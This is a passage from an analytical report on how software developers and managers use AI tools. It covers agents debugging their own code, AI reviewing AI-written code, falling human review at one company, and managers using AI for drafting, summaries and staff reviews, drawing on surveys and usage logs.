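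The agent may also have fixed more of its mistakes before anyone had to ask. Anthropic gives each session a single label, so this kind of debugging would not appear in the figures. Suppose a developer asks for the shop's cancellation button. The agent writes it, runs the tests, finds that gift-card refunds fail, fixes the fault and reruns the tests. Anthropic would count the whole session as building something new. If the agent had stopped after writing the code, and the developer had opened a second session to fix the refunds, Anthropic would have counted one session for building and one for fixing. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, which is enough to include such repairs.

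Higher success rates fit both of these last two explanations. Telling them apart would require counting how often a test fails during a building session and the agent then changes the code. A rise in that count would mean agents were repairing more of their own faults, and a fall would mean they were making fewer. Anthropic already uses a model to check each session for errors, failed tests and repeated attempts, so it could probably publish a similar count.

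Some repairs may also have moved out of the sample. Anthropic excluded sessions that ran through other companies' code editors, and sessions in which a single command started the agent and no conversation followed. Much of this excluded use is automated. If a company set up an agent to respond to every failed test without a developer asking, the agent's repairs would no longer appear in the sample.

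People may have asked Claude Code for more repairs even as the share of sessions for fixing code fell to 19%. This would be the case if the total number of sessions grew by more than about 74% over the seven months. Anthropic does not report monthly totals, but it notes that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. Growth of 74% is therefore quite possible.

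### Which version of the claim survives

It is reasonable to say that, up to 2025, developers used AI chat and completion tools more for writing code than for debugging it, but not that they usually debugged without AI. More than half of the AI users in Stack Overflow's survey were already debugging with AI in 2024, the year before Bonin and colleagues published.

By late 2025, it was probably no longer true that developers who used coding agents debugged the generated code themselves. Agents spread quickly. Stack Overflow found that 31% of respondents used them in 2025, and 59% did in a smaller survey in April 2026. With a chat tool, a developer normally has to run the code, notice the failure and decide whether to go back to the AI. An agent can do all of that before the developer looks at the result. The developer is then more likely to be left with faults that the agent's tests didn't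 catch, such as a refund that goes through correctly but breaks the shop's rules.

People probably still do most of the debugging in live systems that customers are using. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, only 20% of those developing with AI used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot such systems, compared with 61% who used it for debugging. Some of this gap must come from developers who don't run live systems at all. But a mistake also does more harm in a live system than on a developer's own computer, where it wastes a few minutes. An agent that gets a repair wrong in a live online shop could send thousands of refunds to the wrong cards.

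## Review and testing: who checks the code

Even when an agent can write, test and repair a feature, someone still has to decide whether it is good enough to release. In the Polish survey, developers and managers differed more in their use of AI for code review than for any other task. But "using AI for code review" can mean several things, some of which save people work while others create it. In one company's logs, AI did more of the reviewing as it wrote more of the code. There is much less evidence on whether senior developers and managers are taking on more of the checking that people still do.

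### Three things called AI code review

Developers may use AI to review code that a person wrote. For example, a developer writes the cancellation button for the online shop, then asks ChatGPT to look for faults before a colleague sees it. This adds a check with little effort. Most people who reported using AI for code review in the Polish survey probably meant something like this, because coding agents were not yet common when they answered.

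AI can also create review work, since a person may read the code it writes. A developer who spends an afternoon reading an agent's code isn't using AI for review, but might still tick "code review" on a questionnaire about AI.

Finally, AI may review code that AI wrote. An agent writes the code for the button, a review bot comments on it, and the agent revises it, perhaps before any person has looked at it. People can then read less of the code, or none of it.

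A rise in "AI code review" could mean that people spend either more or less time checking code. To find out which, researchers would have to ask survey respondents who wrote the code and who read it.

### When AI writes both the code and the tests

The same ambiguity affects testing. If a developer writes the cancellation code and AI writes the tests, each interprets the specification separately. If their interpretations differ, a test will probably fail, and somebody has to work out which one is right. If AI writes both, the code and the tests may reflect the same misunderstanding.

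Suppose the specification allows customers to cancel "until the warehouse prints the shipping label". Some orders go out in two parcels, each with its own label. The shop wants to refuse cancellations once the first label is printed, but the agent assumes the rule refers to the last one. It writes the code on that assumption, and then three tests:

| Labels printed | What the code does | What the test expects | What the shop wants |
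|---|---|---|---|
| None | cancels | cancels | cancels |
| One of two | cancels | cancels | refuses |
| Both | refuses | refuses | refuses |

All three tests pass, but a customer whose first parcel is already on the van can cancel, get a full refund and keep whatever arrives. A review bot working from the same specification may well approve the code too, because the code follows a reasonable reading of the rule.

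Tests like these can't catch a mistaken idea of what the software should do, but they are still useful. They catch faults where the agent worked from the right rule but wrote the code wrongly, and they show when a change breaks something that used to work.

A developer who writes both code and tests can make the same mistake, which is one reason to have a colleague review the change. A second copy of the same model is probably a less independent reviewer than a colleague, especially a colleague who knows how the warehouse works. The fault is visible in the second row of the table, so a product manager could spot it without reading the code.

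### A company that set out to double its output

The most detailed evidence on what happens to review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a code change that a developer submits for review, and merging it means accepting it into the product.

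The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, along with logs of when each developer used the AI tools Cursor and Claude Code. Their main estimates use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, of whom 113 had no logged use of either tool.

Early users were already much more productive than non-users, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, rather than comparing users with non-users. They also adjusted for changes in co-workers' output over the same months. Suppose a developer went from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while co-workers whose AI use had not changed went from 20 to 24. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and the co-workers' by 1.2, so the method would attribute growth by a factor of 1.25 (1.5 ÷ 1.2) to AI.

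The company reached its target after ten months. Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 12% at first and about 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at around the same time. AI may have caused some of that too, for instance through better models or review bots, but this method can't measure any such effect.

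The size of the effect is uncertain. Two stricter methods, which compared users only with people who had not yet started, gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant. The company was also unusually favourable to AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Reviewers therefore had more and longer pull requests to read.

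### What happened to review

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5 times. Automated review filled much of the gap:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
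| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were 310 after. If the percentages apply to the same months as the totals, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase.

The number of pull requests with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Approvals without comment rose from 50 to about 155, which is about double per reviewer. He and colleagues found a similar pattern for the typical reviewer, who wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled.

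He and colleagues report that each reviewer's load doubled. They divided all pull requests, including those that no person reviewed, by the number of reviewers. If we count only the pull requests that a person reviewed, the load per reviewer rose about 1.6-fold.

A silent approval may mean that the reviewer barely looked, or that a bot had already caught the small problems and the reviewer had nothing to add. The records don't show which. When people did review AI-written code, they don't seem to have approved it automatically. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-written ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision.

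By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written, and 84% received an automated review. Given the overlap between these groups, AI reviewed AI-written code in at least about 74% of pull requests. By the same reasoning, at least 22% of pull requests were AI-written and had no human reviewer. Some of that was deliberate, since the company had begun to approve some changes automatically.

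The developer who directed the agent may have read every line of those changes before submitting the pull request, and the review records wouldn't show it. But a second person who reads the code also learns how it works, as He and colleagues point out. That benefit is lost when the second reader is a bot, even if the bot finds just as many faults.

### Are reverts a good measure of quality?

To check whether less human review let more bad code through, He and colleagues looked at reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, which is only partly reassuring.

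The number of faulty changes can grow even when their share of all changes is stable. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were about 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as there would have been without AI, and about 1.8 times as many pull requests overall. The number of faults affects the company's customers, and more harmless changes don't make up for those faults.

A revert also happens only if somebody notices the problem and decides that undoing the change is the best response. The shop might take months to discover that customers are cancelling half-shipped orders, and could lose thousands of pounds. A developer would then probably correct the rule rather than remove the cancellation button, so there would be no revert.

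AI may lead developers to repair faulty changes more often instead of undoing them. If an agent can fix a fault in ten minutes, there is less reason to undo the whole change. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than any other type at the company, to about 2.6 times their earlier level per developer. They may have fixed old faults that nobody previously had time for, or new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's records of reported faults.

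The researchers checked whether developers had to fix AI-written changes soon afterwards. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so they seem to have been busier in general rather than busy with repairs. The check misses faults that somebody else fixed and faults that took longer than two weeks to appear.

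A sudden collapse in quality would probably have shown up in reverts, and none did. Reverts are a poor measure of slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to change or rules that are slightly wrong. He et al. reach much the same conclusion.

### How much of the author's time goes on checking

Review records begin when a developer submits a change, so the best evidence on earlier checking is a set of screen recordings from early 2025. They come from an experiment that Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided, for each task, whether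 the developer could use AI.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old models.

The researchers watched recordings of the developers' screens and labelled what they were doing, to within about ten seconds. After discarding faulty recordings, they had 84 hours covering 74 tasks, 44 of which allowed AI. When AI was allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for it, and some writing prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often.

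On a two-hour task, 9% is about eleven minutes. That seems low for people who rejected more than half of the AI's output, and three quarters of whom said they read every line of it. But the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately, so the figure leaves out time spent running the AI's code to see whether it worked. It also leaves out the time a colleague later spent reviewing the pull request, so the total time spent checking must have been higher.

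These proportions have probably changed a lot since then. In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and newer tools. METR (2026) reported that tasks took 18% less time with AI among developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, and 4% less among new recruits. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR thinks both probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI.

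The second experiment did not produce a new breakdown of activities, and one would now be harder to make. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it difficult to report how long each task took. The label "waiting for AI", which a researcher could use in 2025, may not fit a developer who is reviewing one agent's work while two others are still writing. If agents do most of the writing, checking probably takes much more than 9% of the time developers still spend on a task.

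### Engineering leaders who correct AI output

Several companies have since surveyed developers about checking code and generally found that it now takes more time. Digitalisation World's *Decoding the AI productivity paradox in software development* reports that Harness, which sells software for testing and releasing code, surveyed 700 engineering practitioners and managers. ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development* reports that 81% of developers in that survey said they now spent more time reviewing code. Sonar found what it called a "verification bottleneck" in its own survey.

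Both companies sell products for checking code, so they benefit if customers believe that checking is the problem. He and colleagues provide some independent evidence that it is, since human review at the company they studied clearly did not keep up with the amount of code.

The software company Atlassian surveyed more than 1,100 practitioners and about 400 leaders worldwide, according to *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), an article on the Swiss technology news site Inside IT. While 87% of the practitioners agreed that AI helped them write and deliver code faster, 65% of developers reported extra work reviewing AI-written code. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

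InfoQ's summary gives the direction of this difference but not its size. The groups were large enough that a gap of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question would be statistically significant. It is harder to determine what the leaders meant.

For a leader, correcting "AI output" may mean rewriting half of a quarterly plan that AI drafted, rather than fixing code. Developers mostly use AI on code, which they can test, whereas a leader usually has to check a plan by reading it. Leaders could therefore spend longer than developers correcting AI output without reviewing any code.

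They may also have been thinking of their teams. For its *State of Developer Experience Report 2025*, Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers, and asked the managers how much time AI saved their developers rather than themselves. If the 2026 survey asked about correcting AI output in a similar way, some leaders may have given an estimate for the whole team.

The time estimates in these surveys are unreliable. Atlassian's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* reports that only 38% of developers said they saved any time with AI in 2024. A year later, 68% said they saved at least ten hours a week, and in 2026 about 26% did. Real savings are unlikely to have changed that much, and changes in the questions or the sample could explain much of the difference. METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complicated quantitative questions. In METR's first experiment,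 for example, developers believed afterward that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had made them slower.

Atlassian also has an interest in the answer, because it sells software for planning and documenting projects and an AI tool, Rovo Dev, that writes and reviews code. It argues that planning, review, testing and documentation matter more as agents produce more code, which is also an argument for buying its products. This interest may have affected which questions Atlassian asked and which results it emphasised, though it is no reason to think the survey results are false.

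### Is checking moving to senior staff?

He and colleagues cite research which found that experienced developers are better at evaluating and debugging AI output. They also cite a study in which AI increased the maintenance work falling on a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. If junior developers can produce code much faster than they can evaluate it, someone else has to review it.

The company's records do not show reviewing concentrated among fewer developers. The number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, and so did the number of active developers, judging by the total and average numbers of pull requests, so roughly the same proportion of developers reviewed code as before. A few people reviewed far more than everyone else, enough to distort the averages, but He and colleagues do not break down reviewers by seniority.

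After managers started using AI, the number of pull requests they wrote rose by about 86%, compared with 27% to 42% for developers at different levels. The figure for managers is based on only 42 people, many of whom had probably written little code before. Still, the increase means managers were adding to the code that needed review. It is unknown whether they also reviewed more code.

Pressure to produce may push checking onto whoever feels responsible for the product. Inside IT reports that 60% of employees in Atlassian's survey said their employer treated AI use as a sign of productivity. The company that set out to double its output counted merged pull requests, so reviewing a colleague's code did not add to a developer's own total. Senior developers who have to answer for failures have more reason to review the code anyway.

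Atlassian compared leaders with developers at one moment, which can't establish that checking has shifted to senior people, because they may always have done more of it. Researchers would need to follow the same organisation over time. Suppose senior developers make up 20% of a company's staff and wrote 40% of its review comments in 2024. A rise to 60% in 2026 would suggest a shift. If their share stayed at 40% while everyone reviewed twice as much, senior developers would be busier but wouldn't have taken over anyone else's checking.

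Even if senior developers' share of human reviews rose from 40% to 60%, they might not be reviewing more than before. Their share would also rise if bots took over the simple reviews that junior developers used to do. Researchers would therefore need the number of reviews at each level as well as the percentages. He and colleagues may already have most of the data needed, since their data include individual reviews and job titles for about 91% of current employees. Managers' checks of plans and reports would still be missing, because they aren't recorded in a code repository.

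## What managers use AI for: drafting, summaries, planning and staff reviews

Managers use AI mainly to edit and write text, summarise documents and meetings, and look things up. People managers also use it for staff reviews. There is much less evidence that managers use it to run projects, except to report on them. Most of the detailed evidence comes from Microsoft and OpenAI, which sell the tools but also have the best records of how people use them.

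### How often managers use AI

According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, senior people in the United States are more likely than other employees to use AI frequently, meaning at least a few times a week:

| | 2023 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 17% | 51% |
| Managers | 15% | 36% |
| Individual contributors | 9% | 26% |

Gallup, a polling company, uses "leaders" for people who manage other managers. Its individual contributors come from every industry, so they include nurses and shop assistants as well as developers. We therefore can't tell from the table whether managers use AI more than developers do, and they may well use it less. Kemp reports in *Frequent Use of AI in the Workplace Continued to Rise in Q4* that 57% of employees in the technology industry used AI frequently in late 2025, compared with 44% of leaders across all industries.

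Many individual contributors have no AI tools at work, but this explains only part of the difference in AI use between job levels. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports on a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 employees. Among those whose employers provided AI, 67% of leaders used it frequently, compared with 52% of managers, 50% of project managers and 46% of individual contributors. In this group, leaders were about 1.5 times as likely as individual contributors to use AI frequently, rather than about twice as likely, but their lead was still 21 percentage points, the same as among all employees in late 2025.

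Managers may use AI on more days than other people but less heavily. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations that had bought ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for companies. Six months after an organisation adopted it, managers, directors and executives sent fewer messages a week than the average active user at the same company. Trainees and other early-career workers sent eight or nine more a week than average.

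These results are compatible with Gallup's because Gallup's percentages include people who never use AI, while Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues compared only people who had used ChatGPT that week. A manager might also open ChatGPT every morning to edit one email, while a junior analyst might work with it for a whole afternoon.

### Product managers at Microsoft

The most detailed study of one kind of manager is *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (Ulloa, Butler and colleagues, 2025). Between April and June 2025, the researchers emailed a survey to 5,111 product managers in one division of Microsoft, and 885 (17%) responded. The researchers also interviewed 15 of the respondents and obtained usage logs for 731 who consented.

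About five in six of these product managers supervised nobody. Ulloa and colleagues asked only this group which product management tasks they used AI for:

| Task | Share who used AI for it |
|---|---|
| Drafting or refining documents | 73% |
| Summarising documents | 52% |
| Brainstorming | 35% |
| Writing emails or external communications | 33% |
| User research or data analysis | 22% |
| Prototyping or writing code | 12% |
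| Learning a new skill | 9% |

Documents are clearly the most common use. Learning is the least common, although it was one of the top two uses in the Polish survey. It probably ranks last here because Ulloa and colleagues asked about product management tasks, and many people wouldn't think of learning as one.

The published figures for how often product managers reported using AI are 62% daily or almost daily, 16% one to three times a week, and about 4% less often. These add up to only about 82%, close to the share of respondents who supervised nobody. The researchers may have divided by all 885 respondents, including people managers whom they hadn't asked. If so, about 75% of those who answered used AI daily or almost daily.

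Ulloa and colleagues used the logs to compare how often people said they used AI with how many queries they had sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs. The correlation between people's rankings on the two measures was 0.37.

This modest correlation doesn't necessarily mean people misjudged their own use. Most of them answered "daily or almost daily", which covers both someone who sends one query a day and someone who sends fifty. The logs also left out any other AI tools they used. More importantly, nobody compared the logs with the tasks people named, only with how often they said they used AI, so the 73% for documents relies entirely on self-reports.

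Microsoft is also an unusual employer because it sells AI tools, gives them to its staff and urges staff to use them. One respondent said product managers had "no choice" about using AI, and another described colleagues publicising trivial uses to look relevant. The percentages are therefore probably higher than they would have been at most companies in 2025. The ranking of the tasks is more likely to hold elsewhere, because pressure to use AI would presumably affect all of them.

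### Developers are the exception

The phrase "drafting or refining" combines writing something new with improving something that already exists. Microsoft's logs separate the two. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, sampled 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026. An AI model grouped the users by job title and classified the purpose of each prompt:

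| Purpose of the prompt | Program and product managers | Software development and IT |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 30% | 37% |
| Refining text | 28% | 17% |
| Generating content | 12% | 7% |
| Summarising | 5% | 3% |
| Analytical reasoning | 5% | 4% |
| Programming | 4% | 20% |
| Ideation and planning | 2% | 1% |
| Managing meetings | 2% | 1% |

Program managers, who coordinate several related projects, and product managers sent more than twice as many prompts to refine text as to generate it. Much of the work they would report as drafting in a questionnaire is probably editing. For example, a product manager might write a rough specification for the online shop's cancellation button and ask Copilot to make it clearer.

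Refining and generating text together made up 40% of the managers' Copilot prompts and 24% of those from software and IT staff. Some of this difference arises because a fifth of the software group's prompts were for programming. Excluding programming, the shares are 42% and 30%, so the managers still used a larger share of their prompts for writing.

The difference is probably larger across all AI tools, because developers often code with GitHub Copilot or a coding agent, and these logs don't include those requests. Counting them would make writing a smaller share of developers' total use.

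But people in other jobs also use AI to write. Refining text accounted for 28% of prompts from program and product managers, compared with 30% in sales, 31% in human resources, 32% in legal work and 35% in marketing. The software group stands out for its low share, as do engineers and architects at 19%.

Use on consumer accounts is similar. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used AI to classify conversations from ordinary ChatGPT accounts up to July 2025. The United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that writing made up 52% of work messages from people in management and business occupations, and about 40% of work messages overall. It adds that two thirds of writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise modify the user's own text.

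The 52% is hardly distinctive either, since eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) gives 49–50% for other professions, such as education and healthcare. People in computer occupations were more likely to ask for technical help. Work accounted for 57% of their ChatGPT messages, compared with 50% in management and business. These occupational groups are broad, and "management and business" includes many people who don't manage anyone.

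Executives seem to use AI somewhat differently from other managers. In the ChatGPT Enterprise logs, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that every group used ChatGPT for documentation and communication, while engineers were especially likely to use it for technical work and debugging. Executives were relatively more likely to ask for overviews of a topic, facts and figures, or help with legal and financial questions. These requests look more like gathering information than drafting. The Polish survey combined executives with people managers, so it would not show this difference.

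Almost all of this evidence is about chat, and managers may already be using AI differently. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had spread from technical staff to other roles and to all levels of seniority.

### Staff reviews

Ulloa and colleagues asked people managers different questions, including an open-ended one about how they used AI for managerial tasks. Most of those who answered it said they used AI for performance reviews.

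For staff reviews, some managers had AI summarise what colleagues had written about an employee and pick out recurring strengths and weaknesses. Others used it to rephrase feedback they had already written so that the tone matched what they meant. One manager used it to check employees' work against their main priorities, to reduce the manager's own bias.

These uses carry different risks. A manager who asks AI to soften a sentence can see at once whether the meaning has changed, but a summary is harder to check. Suppose six colleagues comment on a developer, and one reports that she ignored a warning about gift-card refunds. If the summary leaves that out, the manager will notice only by reading all six comments, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. AI may well remind a manager of an achievement they had forgotten, but Ulloa and colleagues did not test whether the reviews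 became fairer.

Managers also mentioned using AI to plan for their teams, prepare agendas and training sessions, take meeting notes and write status updates. One had built an agent that gave staff feedback on the brevity and clarity of material for executives. Staff had to run their drafts through it before the manager would read them. This saves the manager time because the agent does some of the checking and staff do some of the rewriting.

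Because these were open answers, they show which uses came to mind but not how common each one is. *How engineering managers can use GenAI* (2025), an article on the technology news site LeadDev, suggests many of the same uses, including summarising colleagues' feedback and turning rough notes into written reviews. It is mostly advice, so it is better evidence of what the tools could do than of what managers did.

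Staff reviews are rare in usage logs. Counts and colleagues also classified the work activities in about 105,000 Copilot conversations from one week in February 2026, using O*NET's categories. Evaluating employees' performance made up less than 0.5% of what users were trying to do. This is consistent with the survey, because most people don't write reviews, those who do may write them only once or twice a year, and the classifier may have counted a request to reword a review as editing, which made up 22% of activity. Reviews can also affect people's pay or promotion, so their share of messages is a poor measure of how much they matter.

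### Which parts of project management?

In the Polish survey, managers and executives were more likely than developers to use AI for "project management". For the cancellation button, that could mean estimating how long it will take to build, scheduling and assigning the work, and tracking its progress. It could also mean settling a dispute between warehouse staff, who want cancellations to stop early, and sales staff, who want them to stay open for longer.

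The evidence for AI use varies a lot between these tasks. The table compares examples that managers gave Ulloa and colleagues or LeadDev with the closest categories in the Copilot conversations:

| Part of project management | Examples from managers | Share of activity among all Copilot Chat users |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating | none directly | estimating costs: under 0.5% |
| Scheduling and planning | drafting team goals, choosing tasks for the next two weeks | planning work: 1%; scheduling operations: under 0.5% |
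| Allocating people | one mention of "allocating resources" | assigning work: under 0.5% |
| Tracking and reporting | status updates, meeting notes, lists of agreed actions | communicating project details: 3%; reports on operations: 2% |
| Resolving conflict | none directly | resolving personnel or operational problems: under 0.5% |

The best support is for tracking and reporting, though mainly for reporting. AI can turn a manager's notes into a status update, but somebody still has to find out whether the code is finished. One of the Microsoft product managers wanted AI assistants to focus on tracking tasks, sending reminders and producing status updates, which suggests the tools did not yet do this well in 2025.

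The clearest example of planning comes from Tarun Eldho Alias, chief technology officer of the health technology start-up Neem. LeadDev reports that he gave ChatGPT the full list of outstanding work, along with feature requests and bug reports, and asked which tasks to do in the next two-week cycle. ChatGPT suggested the most important ones that the team could finish in time. Choosing them involves roughly estimating how long each task will take, so some planning requests may also include estimating.

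The table's percentages cover users in all jobs, so they are weak evidence that managers don't use AI for the other tasks. If project managers had 4% of all conversations and a tenth of those were about estimating, their estimating would make up 0.4% of the total, which rounds to zero.

Only 2% of prompts from program and product managers were for ideation and planning, and another 2% were for managing meetings. Some planning probably appears under other headings, since a request to write a project plan could count as generating content. The logs also exclude actions people take inside other Microsoft programs, such as having Teams recap a meeting, so they understate AI's role in meetings.

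The ChatGPT Enterprise logs can't settle this either, because Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues sorted messages into 60 kinds of task, none of which is specifically for scheduling, allocating people or resolving disputes at work.

A manager who ticks "project management" on a questionnaire may therefore mean only that AI writes the weekly status report. On current evidence, this is probably the most common meaning, which would help explain why so few people in the survey by Giray and colleagues named project planning.

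### Email, documents and meetings

Surveys and logs can't establish whether AI changes how managers spend their time. An experiment with Microsoft 365 Copilot provides some evidence, although its participants were office workers in general rather than managers. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) randomly chose which of 7,137 workers at 66 companies would get access during Copilot's early rollout, then measured how much time the workers spent on different activities over six months.

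| | Average hours a week before | Change with access to Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Email in Outlook | 11.7 | −1.3 |
| Meetings in Teams | 5.2 | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Documents in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 (not significant) |

Time spent on email fell by about 11%. People replied to roughly the same number of email conversations, so they were doing the same work faster.

The average of 1.3 hours includes people who had access but rarely used it. Dillon and colleagues estimated that regular users saved 3.6 hours a week, or 31%, which implies that access turned about 36% of workers into regular users (1.3 ÷ 3.6). The 3.6-hour estimate assumes that only regular users saved time, so it is too high if occasional users also saved some. The paper's abstract gives a figure for a broader group and a later period. In the second half of the experiment, the 80% of workers with access who used Copilot spent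 two fewer hours a week on email.

The experiment was large enough to rule out more than a tiny average reduction in meeting time. The 95% confidence interval runs from about half a minute less to ten minutes more a week. For time in Word, it runs from about five minutes less to 18 minutes more. Even a five-minute saving would be only about 5% of the time that regular Word users had spent on documents, a smaller proportion than the saving for email.

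When at least one colleague also contributed, regular Copilot users finished documents about three days sooner on average. These documents had previously taken about 12 days. There was no detectable change for documents that people wrote alone. These figures measure the time from start to finish, not hours of work. Dillon and colleagues suggest that Copilot may have helped people keep up with their colleagues' edits rather than write faster.

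They think email use changed most because people can change how they handle their own inbox without asking anyone. Shortening or cancelling a meeting requires other people to agree, and few of the participants' colleagues had Copilot. If this is right, AI may save managers less time than their enthusiasm for it suggests, since much of their work involves coordinating other people. Product managers at Microsoft often named meeting recaps as a benefit, but they still have to attend the meetings, so a recap mostly saves them from taking notes.

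Dillon and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing workers who had many close colleagues with Copilot to workers who had few. They found no significant differences, but the test was weak because even in the first group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had access. Another possibility is that people used the time they saved in meetings to discuss more. A better test would give Copilot to whole teams at random, including their managers, and count how many regular meetings each team still held six months later.

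## Why the two groups use AI differently

Developers spend much of their time on code and managers on messages, documents and plans, so they would use AI for different things even if they were equally keen on it. This is probably the main reason for the difference. Other possible reasons are that some AI output is easier to check, that people prefer to do work themselves when they are accountable for it or take pride in it, and that employers give the two groups different tools and targets. These all seem to affect how people use AI, but there is less evidence that they make developers and managers differ.

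### Job content

The share of a group that uses AI for a task equals the share that does the task multiplied by the share of those people who use AI for it. Suppose 95% of developers and 30% of managers write code, and 70% of the people who write code in each group use AI for it. Then 66.5% of developers (0.95 × 0.70) and 21% of managers (0.30 × 0.70) use AI to write code. The gap is 45.5 percentage points, even though people who write code are equally likely to use AI for it in both groups.

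A difference in willingness could produce the same figures. If 95% of managers wrote code but only 22% of those managers used AI for it, the result would again be 21%. Readers can't distinguish these cases from a survey that reports only the final percentages.

The gap in code generation was smaller in the Polish survey, at about 25 points if the two groups were equal in size. If 70% of code writers in each group used AI and about 59% of the managers wrote code, differences in job content alone would produce that gap. That share of managers is plausible because more than a third of the sample worked in very small firms.

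Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, a report by its DORA research programme, has the best data for separating the two factors. For each of 26 tasks, it gives the share of respondents who do the task and the share of those people who use AI for it. The share who do the task ranged from 7% to 60%. Among people who do a given task, AI use ranged only from 48% to 71%, except for calendar management (25%). Writing new code had the highest rate of AI use (71%), while analysing requirements (49%) and internal communication (48%) were near the bottom.

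More than eight times as many people did the most common task as the least common one, but AI use among the people doing a task mostly varied by a factor of about 1.5. This suggests that developers and managers use AI differently more because they do different tasks than because they differ in their willingness to use AI for them. But Google's figures combine all job titles, so managers who write code could use AI for it less than developers do.

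Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues (2025), in *AI Where It Matters*, also separated the two factors, by leaving out anyone who answered "I don't do this task". They surveyed only developers, though. None of the main sources both identifies who does a task and compares the two groups:

| Source | Identifies who does the task | Compares developers with managers |
|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | no | yes |
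| Counts and colleagues (Copilot logs) | no | yes |
| Google | yes | no |
| Choudhuri and colleagues | yes | no |

Google could probably fill this gap with data it already has. DORA's *Survey Questions* lists engineering managers, product managers, project managers and senior executives as separate jobs. If about 70% of the engineering managers who write code use AI for it, a similar share to developers, the difference in code generation between the two groups would need no other explanation.

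AI can change who does a task, which would weaken the comparison. Product managers who start building prototypes because AI makes it possible now count as people who write code, and all of them use AI for it. Including them would make managers who code look unusually willing to use AI.

### Checking cost

Job content doesn't explain why people use AI for some of their own tasks and not others. Part of the answer may be how much work it takes to find out whether the output is right. AI saves time when:

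prompting time + checking time + expected repair time < time to do the work by hand

Expected repair time is the chance of finding an error multiplied by the time needed to fix it. People also miss errors, so a full comparison adds the chance of a missed error multiplied by the harm it causes. The same calculation applies to work done by hand, since people make mistakes too.

These invented figures compare writing a function that already has tests with writing a staff appraisal. Each task takes an hour by hand, and AI makes a serious error 30% of the time in both. All times are in minutes.

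| | Function with tests | Staff appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 5 | 10 |
| Checking | 10 | 30 |
| Chance that the check finds an error, if there is one | 90% | 60% |
| Time to repair an error | 20 | 15 |
| Expected repair time | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| **Time with AI** | **20.4** | **42.7** |
| Cost of a missed error | 120 | 300 |
| Expected cost of missed errors with AI | 3.6 | 36 |
| **Full cost with AI** | **24.0** | **78.7** |
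| **Full cost by hand** | **62.4** | **69.0** |

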